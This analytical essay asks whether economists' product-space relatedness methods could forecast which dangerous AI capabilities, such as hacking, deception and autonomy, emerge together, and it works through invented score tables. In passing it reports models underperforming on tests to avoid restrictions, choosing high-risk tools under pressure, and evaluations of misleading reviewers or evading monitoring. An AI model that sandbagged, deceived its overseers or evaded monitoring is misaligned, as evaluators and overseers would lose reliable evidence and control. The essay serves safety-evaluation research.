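# Can links between AI skills forecast which dangerous capabilities emerge together?

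## The question and the terms it needs

Before releasing a new AI model, the large developers test it for skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or misleading the people who supervise it. These tests take time to build, and no developer can build them all at once. Suppose a developer's newest model has just become good at long coding tasks. Which dangerous skill should the developer test for next? Economists answer a similar question when they use a network of related products to forecast which industries a country will enter. It is an open question whether their method would work on the skills of AI models.

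The developer Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a new general-purpose model on turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the new model to do this, and attributed the change to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Coding skill was a poor warning sign a month earlier, when Opus 4.6 was already good at finding and fixing software flaws but almost never managed to exploit them, even though it looks like an obvious sign in hindsight.

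### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability philosophically, as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". In practice, "tried" means that evaluators have set up the test to get the best out of the model, with clear instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. It doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. The same paper separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). Evaluators see only performance, which is why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

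A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, which can differ from what it is able to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated tools with dangerous powers and put them under pressure, for example by making resources scarce. The models frequently chose the high-risk tools, although they could not have carried out the same actions unaided. A model can also have a skill and seldom use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Its experiments tested milder traits, such as risk aversion and introversion, and models with similar capabilities got predictably different results when their propensities differed.

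A low test score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it can but does not, which complicates forecasting from test scores.

### Three dangerous skills

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber offence, deception and autonomous work among the capabilities to assess, and warns that the science of assessing them is not yet mature.

Cyber offence means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to get in or do damage. A typical task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which evaluators hide a piece of text on a protected machine and the model has to get past the defences and retrieve it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked such skills since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, and now also runs simulated attacks with many steps.

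The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The chapter includes deception in both its list of capabilities and its list of propensities, or tendencies. To measure the capability, evaluators might instruct a model to hide a small flaw in a piece of software so that an expert reviewer misses it. To measure the propensity, they leave the choice to the model. For example, they might mention that a high score on some test will lead to restrictions on the model's use, then watch whether its score drops. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some experiments in which it did.

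Autonomous work means completing a long task without human help, which includes planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. An example is taking a software project from a written specification to a tested program. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success.

### Scores in a table

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models. A score matrix is a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Real score matrices are missing many scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which nobody runs the early benchmarks on late models, and the late benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. Old and new models therefore have few tests in common, though a forecaster would most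 like to have data on those shared tests.

Co-emergence means that two skills pass stated thresholds in the same model, or within a stated short period. In the Firefox test, hacking skill emerged by Opus 4.6 if the threshold is one working attack, but not until Mythos Preview if the threshold is a hundred. Whether hacking co-emerged with a given level of coding skill can therefore depend on the threshold, and a forecaster who chooses thresholds after seeing the scores can make almost any pair of skills meet the definition.

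### Correlation, principal components and factor analysis

Correlation measures how closely two columns of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls, through 0, to 1, when they rise and fall exactly together. Here are five invented models and four invented tests.

| Model | Coding | Hacking | Essays | Persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
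| A | 36 | 40 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| B | 36 | 28 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 76 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

Every pair of tests has a positive correlation, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. The correlation is 0.94 between coding and hacking, and also between essays and persuasion, but only 0.60 between coding and essays and 0.54 between coding and persuasion.

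The invented table has only four tests, so readers can take it in by eye. The matrix in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, so analysts need a summary. In principal component analysis, they put all the tests on a common scale and then find the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the spread.) This sum is the first principal component. In the invented table, it weights the four tests equally, so it ranks the models in the same order as the last column, and it accounts for 77% of the variation in the scores. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. Here it is coding and hacking minus essays and persuasion, and it accounts for another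 20%. Models A and E are relatively stronger in coding and hacking, and B and D in essays and persuasion.

If Z is the rescaled score matrix and N is the number of models, the correlation matrix is R = ZᵀZ/(N − 1). The weights of the first component are the eigenvector of R with the largest eigenvalue. Dividing that eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the component's share of the variation, which in the example is 3.09/4, or 77%.

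Factor analysis begins from an assumption about where scores come from. The analyst supposes that each model has one or a few hidden abilities, and writes

score on a test = loading × ability + error,

with one such product for each ability. The loading expresses how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the error belongs to that test alone. Principal components repackage all the variation in the table, including the quirks of single tests. Factor analysis sets those quirks aside in the error terms, and for that reason *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits it with cleaner estimates of general capabilities. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation across benchmarks. Some researchers compute it by factor analysis, others simply take the first principal component.

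A residual is the part of a score that the general factor doesn't explain. In the example, it is a model's score minus that model's average. Model A's residuals are +6 points in coding and +10 in hacking, while Model B's are -4 and -12. Across the five models, the coding and hacking residuals still correlate at 0.73. A coding score would therefore help predict hacking even if we already knew each model's overall strength. (Five models would be far too few for a real analysis.) The correlation doesn't show why the two go together. Hacking may draw on the same ability as coding, or developers may train for both at once.

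### Filling in a score and forecasting a model

Suppose a sixth model scores 70 on the coding test and nobody has run the other three. A straight-line estimate from the table gives it about 69 for hacking and 61 for persuasion. This is filling in, because the model exists, someone has measured part of its row, and other models have already taken the hacking test. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) does the same exercise, revealing the scores of each model under test on one to fifteen chosen benchmarks and predicting the others.

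Forecasting a future model is harder, because its whole row is blank. The forecaster has to work from information such as the computing power the developer plans to use and the likely release date. In one check, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* removes a group of newer models from the table and predicts their scores from those of older models. This comes closer to forecasting than most checks do, but it also uses some scores that each newer model already had, so it is still filling in missing scores.

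The developer in the opening case falls between the two. The model exists and its coding score is known, but if nobody has built a test for the dangerous skill, that skill's column is blank for every model, and no method that works from correlations can fill it. The best the developer can do is find an older test that resembles the missing one and hope the resemblance holds.

Any claim to forecast needs a held-out test, which checks the prediction against data the forecaster did not use to make it. To test predictions about future models, the forecaster should hide all data after a certain date. Hiding random cells in the table would let the forecaster use later models' results to predict earlier ones, and those later results would not be available in a real forecast.

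### Who would use such a forecast

The most obvious users of such forecasts are AI developers. Most have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks and finds capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research are the most common subjects. Only some of the frameworks deal with models that copy themselves to new servers or deceive their developers about their aims.

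Passing a threshold can disrupt a developer's work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the highest cyber threshold in its framework. It tightened the isolation and monitoring of work with the model, and kept many research jobs on hold until they could meet the new security standard. Earlier warning might have let OpenAI do more of this security engineering in advance.

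Developers also have to decide which tests to build before they need them, and they admit they are unsure. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among its "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. If progress in coding reliably came shortly before one of these two capabilities but not the other, developers would have a good reason to build the test for that capability first.

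Forecasts of co-emergence would also interest regulators. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers who sign up estimate, for each risk, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give ranges or probabilities. A forecast of co-emergence would add whether two of those dates are likely to fall together. OpenAI already assumes some co-emergence in the loss-of-control tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The middle tier combines expert-level work on long tasks with reliable evasion of monitoring, as though a model would acquire both at about the same time. Perhaps it would, but a model that could do the work but not reliably evade monitoring would not clearly fit any tier.

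Even a good forecast would leave one gap in the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies, and most came close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. A network built from benchmarks would not fill this gap, because it covers only the skills that someone has thought to test.

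### Three views of how skills are related

How useful the economists' method could be depends on how AI skills are related, and there are at least three views of that.

One possibility is that models differ mainly in a single general ability, which raises every skill as it grows. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. If that holds for dangerous skills too, the developer in the opening case should track the model's general ability and can ignore links between particular skills.

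Others think that groups of related skills vary together more than a general ability would explain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions. It found three factors, which the researchers named quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. If skills do group this way, progress in coding is a stronger warning of some dangerous skills than of others, and it is worth mapping the links between skills.

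The last view is that some abilities appear unpredictably, absent in smaller models and suddenly present in larger ones. If so, the developer would get little warning from a model's overall strength or its related skills, and would have to test frequently for everything.

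## How economists forecast new industries from existing ones

Economists disagree in much the same way about how countries move into new products. In some models of growth, products form a ladder of quality, and a country always has a slightly more advanced one to move on to. *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) instead assumes that much of what a country needs for one product helps only with certain others. Making cotton shirts takes different skills from making chocolate, though not more or less skill. A cold store for one kind of fruit also works for another kind, but an oil pipeline can't carry fresh fruit.

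Nobody has a complete list of these inputs, which include skills, technology, infrastructure and institutions. (Economists call them "capabilities", a different use of the word from the one in AI testing.) Hidalgo and colleagues therefore estimated how related two products are from the overlap between the countries that export them. If two products need much the same inputs, the same countries should tend to export both, so the method works without identifying the inputs.

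### From export figures to a forecast

The calculation starts with a table of how much each country exports of each product. Raw values mostly reflect size, since large economies export more of nearly everything. The usual correction is revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a measure that the economist Béla Balassa introduced in 1965:

RCA = product's share of the country's exports ÷ product's share of world exports

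If coffee makes up 4% of a country's exports and 0.5% of the world's, the country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in coffee is 8. An RCA of 1 or more counts as a specialism. Marking each specialism 1 and everything else 0 gives a yes/no table, such as this invented one.

| | Shirts | Trousers | Radios | Radars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Country 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
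| Country 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Country 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Country 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proximity of two products is the number of countries that specialise in both, divided by the number that specialise in the more common of the two. Three countries specialise in both shirts and trousers, and four specialise in shirts, so the proximity is 0.75. For radios and radars it is 0.67, and for trousers and radars it is 0. Dividing by the larger count is the cautious choice because it keeps a product that almost every country exports from looking closely related to all the rest. Dividing by the smaller count would give shirts and trousers a proximity of 1, since every country that specialises in trousers also specialises in shirts.

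A country's density for a product it doesn't yet have is the sum of that product's proximities to the country's existing specialisms, divided by the sum of its proximities to all other products. For example, the proximities of radios to shirts, trousers and radars are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.67, which add up to 1.50. Country 1 specialises in shirts and trousers, so its density for radios is 0.83/1.50, or 56%. Its density for radars is only 27%, so the forecast is that it will get into radios before radars.

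In symbols, let M be the yes/no table and k the number of countries that specialise in a product. Then for products p and q and country c,

proximity φ(p,q) = Σ_c M(c,p) M(c,q) / max(k_p, k_q)

density ω(c,p) = Σ_q M(c,q) φ(p,q) / Σ_q φ(p,q)

### What the 2007 map showed

Hidalgo and colleagues applied these formulas to trade in 775 products. Most pairs were weakly linked, with 65% of proximities below 0.2. The stronger links formed a dense core of machinery, metal products and chemicals, with clusters of garments, textiles and electronics around it and fishing and tropical crops further out. Rich countries specialised in products in the core. Sub-Saharan African countries had few specialisms, all at the far edge.

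To see whether countries move along the links, the researchers took products in which a country's RCA was below 0.5 in 1990 and checked them again in 1995. For 79% of products, average density was higher in the countries that had become specialists than in those that had not. The chance of becoming a specialist also rose with the proximity of the nearest existing specialism, from almost zero at 0.1 to about 15% at 0.8. Even a country with a very closely related specialism usually did not make the move within five years.

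Hidalgo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which countries could repeatedly move to any product whose proximity to one they already made was above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.55, Chile and South Korea both reached the core of the product network, but Korea got there much sooner. At 0.65, Chile could not move at all. The researchers suggested that such gaps between products help explain why poor countries fail to catch up.

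None of this was a forecast in the strict sense. The map came from exports in 1998–2000, after the moves it was supposed to account for, and the researchers held it fixed on the grounds that such maps change slowly. (The strengths of its links correlated at 0.69 with those in 1990.)

Density is also biased towards countries that already have many specialisms, as the invented table shows. Country 3 already has the other three products, so its density for radars is 100% whatever the proximities are. Nomaler and Verspagen (2023), in *Related or Unrelated Diversification?*, measured the same effect in the exports of 155 countries. The number of specialisms a country has explains 92% of the variation in density. Adding the number of countries that specialise in the product brings this to 93%, so which products are related to which accounts for very little of the variation. They then split density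 into a part that reflects relatedness and a part that doesn't. Both parts helped to predict new specialisms, but the relatedness part had a strong influence only in countries that were already diversified.

### Nestedness and the economic complexity index

The bias matters so much because of a pattern in trade called nestedness. Less diversified countries export roughly a subset of what more diversified countries export. Nearly every country exports the simple products, and only countries that export almost everything export the rare ones.

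Nestedness can make proximity nearly meaningless. In a perfectly nested table, every country with the rarer of two products also has the more common one. Proximity is then the number of countries with the rarer product divided by the number with the more common one, so any two equally common products get a proximity of 1, even if they share no inputs. Real trade is less extreme, but Albora and Zaccaria (2022), in *Machine learning to assess relatedness*, give an example that comes close. In 2012, 29 countries specialised in industrial ovens, 30 in newspapers and periodicals, and 18 in electric heaters. Ovens shared 18 countries with newspapers and 10 with heaters, which gives them a proximity of 0.60 to newspapers and 0.34 to heaters. The product network's top suggestion for an Italian kitchen manufacturer that exported ovens was therefore newspapers, but the firm went on to export heaters.

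If diversified countries have more of everything, it is natural to want a single score for how advanced an economy is. The economic complexity index, which Hidalgo and Hausmann introduced in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009), is the best known. Its definition is circular. A country's complexity is the average complexity of the products it specialises in, and a product's complexity is the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it:

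ECI(c) = (1/k_c) Σ_p M(c,p) PCI(p)

PCI(p) = (1/k_p) Σ_c M(c,p) ECI(c)

Here k_c is the country's number of specialisms. One solution to the equations gives every country the same score, which is useless. Economists therefore use the next solution (the second eigenvector of the combined equations), in which averaging shrinks the scores but keeps their pattern. The index is closely related to the product network. Huang and Chen (2025) point out in *Across Time and (Product) Space* that the main difference between the two calculations is that the index gives less weight to countries with many specialisms.

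For years nobody could derive the index from a model of production. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, do so, beginning with an imaginary world in which only one input matters. Economy c has the input with probability r_c, and product p requires it with probability q_p. Output is then

Y(c,p) = A [1 − q_p (1 − r_c)]

where A is a constant and the bracket is the chance that the economy is not missing something the product needs. Putting these outputs through the RCA formula gives a simple rule. An economy specialises in a product exactly when

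(r_c − average r)(q_p − average q) ≥ 0

Economies with a better-than-average chance of having the input specialise in the demanding products, and the others specialise in the undemanding ones. The index separates the two groups. An economy exactly at the average specialises in every product, so counting specialisms would wrongly rank it highest, whereas the index places it in the middle.

A product network drawn from this world has two clusters, even though the world has only one input. The RCA formula creates them because it measures each economy against its own total, which removes the stronger economies' general advantage. Clusters on such a map, whether of products or AI skills, may therefore not reflect separate abilities.

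With many inputs, output is the product of one such bracket for each input, so a single missing input can hold production back. Hidalgo and Stojkoski could not solve this version by hand, so they simulated it with 100 economies, 1,000 products and ten inputs. If an economy that was likely to have one input was also likely to have the others, the index ranked the economies by their average level of inputs. It still did so when only 40% of each probability was shared across an economy's inputs and the rest was random, but it stopped working when the shared part fell to about 35%. The index also fails if output is a number for the economy times a number for the product, because every RCA is then 1 and the index cannot rank the economies.

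The same simulations produce a map with a dense core of complex products when the inputs tend to occur together, as they seem to in trade. They produce a ring when each economy has only a run of neighbouring inputs. Academic research forms such a ring, running from medicine through biology, chemistry, physics and computer science to economics, then back through neuroscience to medicine. No single score can describe a ring, because no position on it is higher than another. The simulations show that a given pattern of inputs can produce a given map, but other patterns might produce the same one.

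### General and specialised human skills

Work on human skills bears more directly on AI, and the order in which people learn skills matters. Proximity is symmetric between two products, so it cannot show that one comes before the other. *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2024) allows links between skills to be asymmetric. It uses American surveys that rate how much of each skill an occupation needs, and sorts 120 skills into 31 general, 43 intermediate and 46 specific ones. Most jobs need a fair amount of general skills such as oral expression and critical thinking. Few jobs need specific skills such as programming or fine arts, but those that do often need them at a high level.

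For each pair of skills, the researchers compared the probability that a job needing the first also needs the second with the probability of the reverse. Jobs that need programming usually need mathematics, but the reverse is true less often, so they drew an arrow from mathematics to programming. Another arrow runs from oral expression to negotiation. The resulting tree is only partly nested, because some specialised skills, such as repairing, don't rest mainly on the general ones.

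The arrows are weaker evidence of dependence than they look. The ratio of the two conditional probabilities always equals the ratio of how common the two skills are, so an arrow will point from the more common skill to the rarer one even if neither depends on the other. Independent skills would give equal conditional probabilities only if they were equally common, though the paper omits this condition. The evidence for dependence therefore rests largely on the statistical filters the researchers used to choose which pairs get an arrow.

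Hosseinioun and colleagues have better evidence from careers. In data that included 70 million job changes, people moved further along the nested branches as their careers advanced. The extra pay for specialised skills on those branches largely disappeared for workers who lacked the general skills underneath. But the tree describes what occupations require, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether its order comes from how people learn or from how employers arrange seniority.

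If AI skills had this structure, general skills would be necessary for many specialised ones but sufficient for none. A forecaster who knew that a model had the general skills could tell which specialised skills were possible, but not which would come next.

### How good are the forecasts?

Economists usually test relatedness with a regression. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, which also derives the effect from a model of shared inputs, writes it in this form:

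later output = B₁ × present output + B₂ × relatedness + other terms

*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) treats a positive and statistically significant B₂ as evidence that relatedness matters, and many studies have found one. But even a small effect can be highly significant in a large dataset, and a forecaster needs to know how much the second term adds to the first.

New specialisms are also rare. Nomaler and Verspagen found that, between 2012 and 2018, countries gained a new specialism in only 3.8% of the cases where they could have.

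In *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021) tested the product network on countries that were not used to build it. They set aside 13 countries at a time, built the network from the rest and used it to predict what those 13 would export five years later, until they had covered all 169 countries. They counted only products in which a country's RCA started below 0.25, so that a country hovering around the threshold of 1 would not be mistaken for a new exporter.

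The network was compared with two simple baselines. One was a random network, which used the density formula with scrambled proximities. The other ignored relatedness and ranked products by the country's current RCA, so a product with an RCA of 0.2 ranked above one with an RCA of 0.1.

Across all countries combined, the product network did only slightly better than the random one. Among each method's 1,000 highest-ranked predictions, the current-export baseline was right more than twice as often as the product network.

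A random network can forecast to some extent because diversified countries add more new products than others do, and the density formula gives them high scores for every product, as it did for Country 3. Tacchella and colleagues also scored the top ten predictions for each country separately, which removes this advantage. On that measure the random network did much worse than the product network. The product network therefore contains some information about which products suit which country, but it still didn't beat the current-export baseline.

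Tacchella and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. The first is a shortage of data: about 5,000 products form some 12.5 million pairs, and there are only about 170 countries from which to estimate their proximities. Most of the apparent structure is noise, and a good estimate could take tens or hundreds of thousands of observations. The second reason is nestedness. A country's diversification has such a large effect on which products it exports that the effect of relatedness is small by comparison.

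They then tried decision trees, which sort countries by a series of yes/no questions about their exports. A tree can pick up combinations of several products, and it can treat the absence of a product as evidence too. Averaging or chaining many trees reduces the risk of fitting noise. This raised precision in the top 1,000 by 350% over the product network. The researchers also used trees to build a new map, known as an embedding, in which products lie close together if the trees make similar predictions about them. Feeding distances on that map into the density formula raised precision by 259%. (The paper's discussion puts the gains at 3.5 and 2.6 times, which would be somewhat smaller.)

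The test held out countries but not years, so when the trees predicted one country's exports in 2018, they could use other countries' exports from that year. Albora, Pietronero and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test in *Product Progression*. They trained on data up to 2013, predicted exports in 2018, and counted a product as new only if the country's RCA had stayed below 0.25 in every earlier year.

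On average, the best trees got 0.58 of their top ten predictions per country right, against 0.39 for the current-export baseline. Of about 412,000 combinations of country and product that could have become new exports, 2,561 did. The trees flagged 6,925 combinations, 203 of which became new exports. That precision of 2.9% is nearly five times the rate of a random guess, but the baseline's was 2.3%. Precision improved when the researchers allowed more time, because countries often began exporting a predicted product later than forecast.

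### The case for relatedness after these tests

Tacchella and colleagues argue that relatedness does matter to how economies develop but that economists have measured it poorly, since better methods extracted much more from the same trade data. Their trees support this view only partly, because the trees' inputs include the country's current RCA in the product being forecast, which is all that the baseline uses. The embedding supports it more strongly, because its forecasts use the density formula and change only the distances between products.

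Another defence is to correct density for diversification. Pinheiro, Alshamsi and colleagues (2018), in *Shooting High or Low*, had already proposed relative density, which compares a product only with the other products the same country could still enter:

relative density = (density − average density of the country's options) / their standard deviation

This makes countries comparable and is the right measure for asking which product a given country will enter next, but it doesn't always forecast better. When Tacchella and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, the scores got worse about 45% of the time, because diversification is itself a good predictor.

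The most encouraging results come from data on firms. Albora and Zaccaria obtained export records for 71,826 Italian firms. These records weaken both causes of the earlier failure. The table has far more rows than a table of countries, and it isn't nested, because firms specialise and fall into blocks that make similar things. On firms they kept out of the training data, the methods scored as follows.

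| Method, built from firm data | Correct among top 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|
| Current exports only | 15.6% |
| Product network | 20.7% |
| Product network, with less weight on diversified firms | 26.5% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 39.9% |

Here the simple product network does beat the current-export baseline. Albora and Zaccaria also found that relatedness depends on whose activities one counts. A network built from country data predicted that one firm, which sold coral jewellery, would move into molluscs, because countries with a coastline often export both. That link doesn't apply to a jeweller, and the firm moved into precious-metal jewellery instead. A network built from one kind of actor can therefore make wrong predictions about another, and it is not obvious in advance whether AI models will resemble countries or firms.

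A common complaint about decision trees is that nobody can see why they make a prediction. In *Which products activate a product?*, Fessina, Albora and colleagues (2022) partly addressed this. For each of 5,040 products, they identified the broad sectors that most helped the trees to predict it, and called these its explainers. For example, the explainers of vacuum cleaners include electrical machinery. They then mapped the products, placing those with similar explainers close together.

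Among the top ten predictions for each country, this map was right 4.7% of the time, against 3.9% for predictions from current exports. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was slightly worse, at 0.035 against 0.037. Combining the map with current exports raised the F1 score to 0.039, so the map evidently contains some information that current export figures don't, though the gain is small.

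*Scarce or Missed Opportunities?* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures relatedness between countries instead of between products. It finds the countries whose exports most resemble a given country's and identifies the products those peers already specialise in, using data on 105 countries from 1962 to 2024. Of the tenth of products most common among a country's peers, 26.3% became specialisms within ten years, compared with 4.9% of the least common tenth. The link held after the researchers controlled for ordinary density and for fixed differences between products and between countries in each year. The peer measure and ordinary density shared only about half of their top candidates, so a forecaster could gain by using both.

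These hit rates look far better than those of Albora, Pietronero and colleagues, but the task was easier because the window was twice as long and a product whose RCA was just under 1 still counted as a candidate.

Lee and colleagues also show that a method can predict well without giving its users the information they most want. In Latin America, 30.7% of the products it ranked highest became specialisms, the same as the world average. But only 2.4% of those top-ranked products were manufactures of above-average complexity, compared with 16.8% in East and Southeast Asia. Most of the correct predictions were for products that would do little to upgrade the economy.

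### Moves into unrelated products

Countries sometimes enter a product that has little relation to anything they already make. Pinheiro and colleagues looked for such moves in the exports of 93 countries between 1965 and 2014. They counted a move as unrelated if the new product was less related to the country's exports than the average product it could still have entered. Only 7.2% of their observations qualified.

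Although 92.8% of moves follow relatedness, the product network predicts them poorly because being more related than average is a low bar. A country may have hundreds of products above its average and enter only a handful of them, so relatedness is much better at ruling products out than at picking the next one.

Countries made most of their moves into unrelated products at a middle level of development, and made more of them if their people were well educated. Poor and rich countries stayed closer to the products they already made. A forecaster who relied on relatedness would therefore make more mistakes about middle-income countries than about poor or rich ones. Countries that entered more unrelated products also grew about 0.5% a year faster afterwards than similar countries did, although that doesn't show that the moves caused the growth.

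## Building a relatedness network from AI test scores

Nobody appears to have published a relatedness network for dangerous AI skills. Economists have used their methods to map the countries and technologies behind AI, but not what the models can do. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 103 traded goods that AI relies on, such as memory chips, and calculates each country's density for the ones it didn't yet specialise in. Its raw index of a country's current strength, which gives more weight to complex goods, correlates at 0.997 with a simple count of the country's specialisms. Countries with more potential in 2007–2011 later raised the share of these goods in their exports, but the link with new specialisms was too weak to rule out chance. Moon and colleagues say their results are not a validated forecast.

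In *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021) did a similar analysis of about 43,000 AI patents from 1974 to 2018. They linked technologies that occur together more often than expected by chance, and found that AI technologies had become more closely related overall while the core ones grew more distinct from each other. Neither study can be used to predict what a developer's next model will be able to do, so the example below is invented.

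### Models as countries, tests as products

In the AI version of the network, models replace countries, skill tests replace products, and a pass mark replaces comparative advantage. The formulas for proximity and density work on any yes/no table, so they need no change. The difficulties come from the assumptions behind each replacement.

Treating models as countries assumes that each row of the table is a separate piece of evidence. Two countries that both export shirts and trousers are at least different economies, but two models may be near-copies, because developers release the same model in several sizes and distil large models, which means training a smaller one to imitate the larger one's output. The 15 models that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* come from only three families, and five are distilled.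 Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. The small distilled models kept much of the reasoning ability but lost knowledge.

Further training can also change the links. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Most benchmarks were strongly correlated in both groups, but the pattern of correlations differed noticeably. A network built from one group may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

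The idea of "entering" a new skill is also a problem, because a released model mostly stays as it is, whereas a country adds products over decades to those it already makes. If a model has a high density for hacking, the forecast therefore applies to the developer's next model, which may have a different design and different training data.

Treating tests as products assumes that each test measures one skill and that the set of tests is reasonably complete. Customs offices classify everything that crosses a border, but a skill has a test only if someone built one. If researchers have built five coding tests and one chemistry test, coding enters every density calculation five times and chemistry only once. Blank cells are also harder to interpret than in trade data. A country with no recorded exports of radios probably doesn't export radios, but a model with no score on a deception test may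 not have taken it, and counting the blank as a fail would add a result that nobody observed.

The pass mark is the biggest departure from the original method. A country's RCAs, weighted by each product's share of world trade, always average exactly 1, so no country can be above 1 in everything. Test scores have no common unit like the dollar, so a model's skills can't be divided into shares the way a country's exports can. Getting better at chemistry doesn't count against a model in coding, so a strong model can pass every test.

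With a pass mark, the table therefore directly reflects general ability. If models differed only in overall strength and tests only in difficulty, the table would be perfectly nested, and high proximities would not be evidence of shared inputs. *Nestedness in complex networks* (Mariani, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reviews nested patterns in systems as different as ecological networks and world trade.

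### A worked example

This example uses six invented models and five tests. "Exploits" means turning software flaws into working attacks. "Deception" means misleading a reviewer when instructed to, so that test measures capability.

| Model | Coding | Chemistry | Long tasks | Exploits | Deception | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
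| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The proximities between exploits and four other skills help identify which of Models 1 to 4 is closest to passing exploits. Two models pass both exploits and coding, and six pass coding, so the proximity is 2/6, or 0.33. One model passes both exploits and chemistry, and three pass chemistry, which also gives 0.33. For long tasks the proximity is 2/4, or 0.50. For deception it is 1/2, or 0.50, because two models pass exploits and one of them passes deception. The four proximities add up to 1.67.

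A model's density for exploits is the sum of the proximities for the tests it passes, divided by 1.67. Model 3 passes coding and long tasks, so its density is (0.33 + 0.50)/1.67, or 0.50. The other densities are 0.20 for Model 1, 0.40 for Model 2 and 0.70 for Model 4.

Model 4 scores highest, but mainly because it passes more tests. Only Models 2 and 3 pass the same number, so only the difference between their scores reflects relatedness. Model 3 scores higher than Model 2 because long tasks are more closely related to exploits than chemistry is.

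To isolate that part, we can fit a straight line that predicts density from the number of tests passed, a crude measure of general ability. Each extra test passed adds 0.25 to the predicted density.

| Model | Density for exploits | Density expected from tests passed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

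The line accounts for 96% of the variation in density, close to the 92% that Nomaler and Verspagen found for countries. After the line is subtracted, Model 3 leads and Model 4 has no advantage. This residual shows only whether knowing a model's particular skills adds anything to knowing how strong it is. General ability is also a real reason to expect new skills, so Model 3's lead doesn't make it the most likely to pass exploits first. A forecaster who wants to predict which model will do so should keep both the density and the residual.

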